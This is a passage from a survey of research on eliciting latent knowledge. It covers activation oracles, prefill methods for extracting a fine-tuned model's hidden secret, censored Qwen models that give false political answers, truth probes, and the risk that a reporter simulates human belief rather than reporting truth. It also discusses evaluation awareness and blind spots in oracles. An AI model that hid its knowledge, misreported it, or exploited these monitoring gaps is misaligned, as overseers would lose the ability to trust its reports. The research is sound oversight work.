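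In the most effective method, the auditor starts the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and lets the model continue, which requires no access to its activations. This method and a similar one succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but did poorly with Taboo. Tools that read the activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it.

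Their first draft made those tools look much better on Taboo because they had fine-tuned the model only on conversations about the secret, which biased its activations towards the secret all the time. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Any experiment with a narrowly fine-tuned model could have the same flaw.

### Reporters that read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, came closer to building the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had imagined. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that has learned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The researchers insert each activation *v* at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt by adding it to the oracle's own activation *h* there, rescaled to the same length:

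new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about another model's instructions, classified texts (for instance, as true or false), and predicted the words just before or after the activations it received. None of the activations in its training came from a model with a secret. Even so, it named the secret Taboo word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read activations, and identified the encoded instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent.

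*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this kind of reporter might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone, much as a human simulator answers from the footage. The secret-word test guards against this because the word isn't in the text. On ordinary questions, an oracle that relies on the text can give the same answer as one that reads the model's knowledge from its activations.

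Other work on oracles is mostly about reliability. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and finds that an oracle's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle might not mention tampering even if the model knew about it.

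Researchers are already using oracles to ask about a model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a purpose-built model believes it is being evaluated, and presents the two possible answers in both orders because an oracle may be biased toward the one it read last. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, whereas the original oracle read one layer at a time.

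### Models that their developers taught to censor

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models with artificial secrets may not represent dishonesty in real products well. They studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developers train to censor politically sensitive subjects. These models often make false claims about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the information.

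The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compiled over 1,500 facts to check the answers against. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of their two main models gave 26 per cent of the facts when asked normally, and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Having the model continue a document instead of answering in a chat format was also effective. No method removed all the false answers.

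The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its answers as if another model had written it, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes also detected the falsehoods, although they were trained only on unrelated statements that followed an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate.

These results are encouraging because nobody built the models for the experiment and the false answers don't follow a one-line rule. But the results don't distinguish a model's beliefs from what well-informed people would say. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts, another model checked them, and people had written about all of these subjects at length. The document that worked so well had the model write the reply of an "Unbiased AI", so the model may have been simulating a better-informed speaker, who would answer these questions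 correctly.

### What a trained-in error leaves out

Bob's mistakes came from brief fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn the right answers first and only later learn to answer differently for Bob. A mistake added so late in training may be little more than a correction made in the late layers, which would explain why the middle layers kept the truth. A human simulator would develop during pretraining on an enormous amount of human text, alongside the model's knowledge of the facts and perhaps in the same layers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural mechanisms, and that what it added did not have to compete with much other knowledge for space.

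Mallen and colleagues also trained their probes on prompts with Alice, where the model was answering truthfully, so the probes could pick up whatever the model does in that case. A human simulator never answers by reporting what it knows, even when its answers are right. The paper mentions a model like this, whose answers are never based on the truth but are wrong only where nobody can check them, and leaves it to future work.

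The chameleon hypothesis suggests that a pretrained model has central answers that it adjusts to each speaker. A model has no room to represent every person's opinions all the time, and Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that in most contexts one keeps track of what Jennifer Aniston knows. But what an ordinary, well-informed person would say is useful for predicting almost any text. If the central answers are that person's answers, the middle layers would contain a human simulator, and a probe on the 12 quirky datasets would give nearly the same results as if it had found the truth.

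## What ordinary models represent about truth and about other people's beliefs

Researchers train quirky models to make mistakes, so these models can't show whether ordinary training produces separate truth and simulator features. Other groups have probed unaltered models, or changed what a model says and checked whether its truth feature also changed. Their results are also evidence about which feature a probe picks up when it learns from simple true and false statements.

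### Training a truth probe

The usual recipe comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who published it in 2024. They chose statements that are uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with false ones of the same form. The researcher gives the model each statement and records the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. She does this at one layer and subtracts the average over all the statements to get *h*. A standard fitting method, logistic regression, then finds weights *w* for which

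P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

is as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. A score *w·h* of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The weights *w* are the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark found that their probes carried over well from one set of statements to another. They also pushed a model's activations along the truth direction, which made the model more likely to call a false statement true. This is evidence that the direction plays some part in the model's judgement.

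But people label uncontroversial statements correctly, so using them leaves the same ambiguity as in the SmartVault. Good results on more such statements can't show whether a method finds the truth or what people would say.

### How far the direction carries

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some statements required the model only to recall facts about cities, while others also required counting or arithmetic.

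In the main model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe classified nearly all of them backwards in layers 4 to 10. A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country belong together would make the same errors. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

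Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier probes failed on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes were to blame and suggests that the language model matters more. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to question-answering tests such as TriviaQA.

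The table gives the AUROC for some transfers in the 8-billion-parameter model. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain city statements, layers 4 to 10 | Negated city statements | About 0 |
| Sums with one operation | City statements that need only recall | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |
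| Counting which of two cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.57 |

A probe trained directly on the five-city task reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain much of the answer, but along a direction that a probe trained on the simpler task doesn't find. This is a problem for easy-to-hard generalization, because whether a complicated plan leaves the diamond in place also depends on many intermediate results. But the harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only reason the directions differ.

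The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Both directions separated true statements from false ones, so two probes can point in unrelated directions even though they track the same property.

### A character who misses the swap

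Models also represent what someone in a story believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses short stories that each have two versions. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story. This statement is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

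They trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Some probes were trained to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and others whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads in most layers could predict the truth. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. On some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief.

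Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. When the character had missed the change, Mistral correctly said what she believed only 33 per cent of the time and usually gave the true state of affairs instead. Pushing the activations along the direction for "she believes it, but it is false" raised accuracy on these stories to 66 per cent, but lowered it from 95 to 85 per cent on the stories where she had seen the change. Pushing along random directions, or along the direction for her belief alone, had no effect.

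This is good evidence that an ordinary model can represent the truth and someone's mistaken view of it separately. In a model of this size, the truth was also easier to find than the mistaken view. That may not hold for stronger models, because GPT-4 answered 98 per cent of the same false-belief questions correctly and so must have worked out the characters' views well.

Still, Noor's position differs from that of the person who labels a reporter's training data. The story says the milk has changed, so anyone who reads it knows the truth. This experiment therefore can't distinguish a feature for the truth from one for what a reader would believe. In the SmartVault, the human misses the swap, and nothing in the text says it happened.

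### What people of an era believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's beliefs as true. They used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had another model write 120 false statements that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

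They tried several ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to play the characters. The lightest was an instruction in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the models on 300 answers written in character, and used a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which also trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general.

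They measured the effect with probes trained on 800 true and 800 false simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged it to see whether it stood by the claim. In another test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

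| Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Defended when challenged, per cent | Used in later reasoning, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The first two rows use false beliefs from the character's era. In the last row, the rise is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

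Ordinary role-play therefore changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores. With only an instruction in the prompt, the model gave the character's identity every time, yet its truth representation hardly changed. Scores fell less for claims the character would accept than for claims the character would reject. Deeper training moved the scores more and could also rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. Training a new probe requires statements with known answers.

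Sturgeon and colleagues report the result that bears most directly on human simulators in an appendix. They trained a second probe to separate the false claims that an era accepted from those it rejected. The probe was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction).

Suppose a model stores truth and acceptance on two such axes. The easy training statements are either true and accepted, at (1, 1), or false and rejected, at (−1, −1). A probe trained on these could weight both axes equally, and it would then give the aether claim, at (−1, 1), a score of 0, halfway between true and false. The actual truth probe gave false claims that people of the era accepted an average score of −1.10, slightly below the −0.97 it gave false claims they rejected. Claims that were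 true and accepted scored +0.41. So the probe put almost no weight on what people of the era believed, even though the model represented something that tracked those beliefs.

The right angle is weaker evidence than the scores. Both groups in the second probe's training set were false, so truth couldn't help separate them. The truth directions for city statements with and without a question were also nearly at right angles. The second probe may not have found a belief feature, since the instructions for writing the statements called for superseded theories in one group and included fabricated claims in the other. A probe that told real doctrines from invented ones could do well on that task.

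A larger gap between this experiment and the human simulator is that the experiment separates truth from the beliefs of people who are mostly long dead, while the people who label a reporter's answers are alive now. It also uses the modern consensus as its standard of truth, so a probe for what an informed person today would say would reject the aether just as firmly as a probe for truth.

Sturgeon and colleagues could train their second probe because the era's mistakes had since been corrected. No such corrections exist for what people have yet to discover, so the method can't show that the truth direction still tracks truth in those cases. It also doesn't show that a search without such labels would find truth rather than what people accept. If Burns is right that a model represents only a few belief-like features, both might be among them, but we would still have to choose between them.

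### Facts that researchers implanted

Another way to separate a model's beliefs from ordinary opinion is to change the beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). One method was a persuasive prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true.

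They then applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge. For both the fine-tuned and the prompted models, it usually scored the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. But when a second model argued against the claim, the fine-tuned models mostly kept to it while the prompted ones often gave it up, a difference the probe alone would not have revealed.

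Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, trained probes on the correct labels for all but one of the subjects, and tested the probes on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. A vault owner could not run this test on questions nobody can answer, because it needs correct labels for the other implanted facts.

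A probe that follows an implanted fact may be tracking what the model thinks the public believes instead of what the model itself believes. The generated documents describe a world where the claim is true and everybody says so, so the fine-tuned model learns the public's opinion along with the fact. A more informative experiment would fine-tune the model on documents in which a few specialists have discovered that cakes bake best at 450°F while cooks everywhere still believe 350°F is best. The probe's scores for the two claims would then show whether it tracks the model's belief or the public's.

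The result for prompts is also hard to reconcile with the role-playing study, where a prompt hardly changed the truth scores. But the role-playing prompt tells the model who is speaking, while the other prompt argues that a particular claim is true. A probe's scores might reasonably change in response to an argument but not to an assigned role.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, provide some support for this explanation. They measured how a probe's score for a sentence such as "The children are wet" changes after the model has read "Four children are playing in some water". The probes generally responded to such context, and the researchers also found evidence that the model uses the probes' directions when it draws the inference. A probe's score can therefore reflect whether a sentence is true given the preceding text. However, unrelated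 sentences and strings of random characters often changed the scores too.

### Truth or plausibility

A more general objection is that truth probes may detect how likely, familiar or coherent a sentence is rather than whether it is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who built an early truth probe in 2023, found that its scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that truth is hard to isolate, especially using coherence alone, because a probe can use any property that correlates with truth in the training data. One such property is how many people believe a statement.

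If a probe scores a claim highly because it resembles what people generally write, the probe would be a kind of human simulator. Its score would estimate people's opinion, even if the model has no separate feature for a particular person's beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues found signs of this in their stricter probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding interpretable parts in a model's activations, to break the probe's direction into simpler features. Some features responded to truth and falsehood, but others responded to "normalness", meaning text that is statistically typical or culturally conservative. The generated documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up on that.

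Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence, but offer some evidence that the scores reflect more than this. After role-play fine-tuning, the model defended about 7 per cent of the claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. Claims that sound more plausible might score higher and also be easier to defend, so the researchers looked at how much training had changed each claim's score. They found a similar but weaker relationship (a correlation of 0.15, down from 0.21).

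The aether claims are also slight evidence that the truth probe doesn't just measure how many supporters a claim has had. Old books state these claims confidently, yet the probe scored them no higher than claims that nobody of the period would have accepted. But most modern texts that mention the aether say it doesn't exist, so a probe for what people write today would give the same result.

Schouten and colleagues concede that it is hard to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones, and say their results are useful whoever the beliefs belong to. That is reasonable for their purpose of studying how models use context, but the main question for ELK is whose beliefs they are.

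### Asking the model for a number

It might be simpler to ask a model how likely something is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested how well this works without looking at activations. It gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Of the 16 questions about each case, three asked for a probability in some form, and the rest asked for decisions, such as whether to accept a bet.

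They then looked for a single number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's degree of belief, that would predict all 16 answers. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, one version of their formula is

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit z − logit τ),

where logit *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and α and β are fitted to the model's answers. With invented values of α = 0, β = 5 and *z* = 0.25, the model says "yes" 81 per cent of the time if the instructions are to act above a 20 per cent chance. If the threshold is one third, it says "yes" only 12 per cent of the time.

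Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' answers well from one number. They tried to rank cases by answers they had held back, and got 80 to 95 per cent of the pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50. The best models' stated probability alone improved on guessing by over 90 per cent as much as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and their decisions depended more on how the researchers framed the problem. In two models that the researchers studied further, about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

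These results suggest that the owner of an honest model can learn most of what it would act on by asking it for a probability. But the researchers infer *z* entirely from the model's answers. A human simulator that always worked out what a careful person would think could also answer 16 questions consistently, and *z* would then measure that person's belief.

Smolin and Wilder checked whether the answers held any information about the real outcome beyond what *z* captured, and for capable models there was usually little. The check would miss knowledge that never affects an answer. They suggest using behaviour to specify what researchers should look for inside a model. That would help find the belief behind the model's answers, but if the vault's reporter answers as the vault's owner would, the search would lead to the owner's belief.
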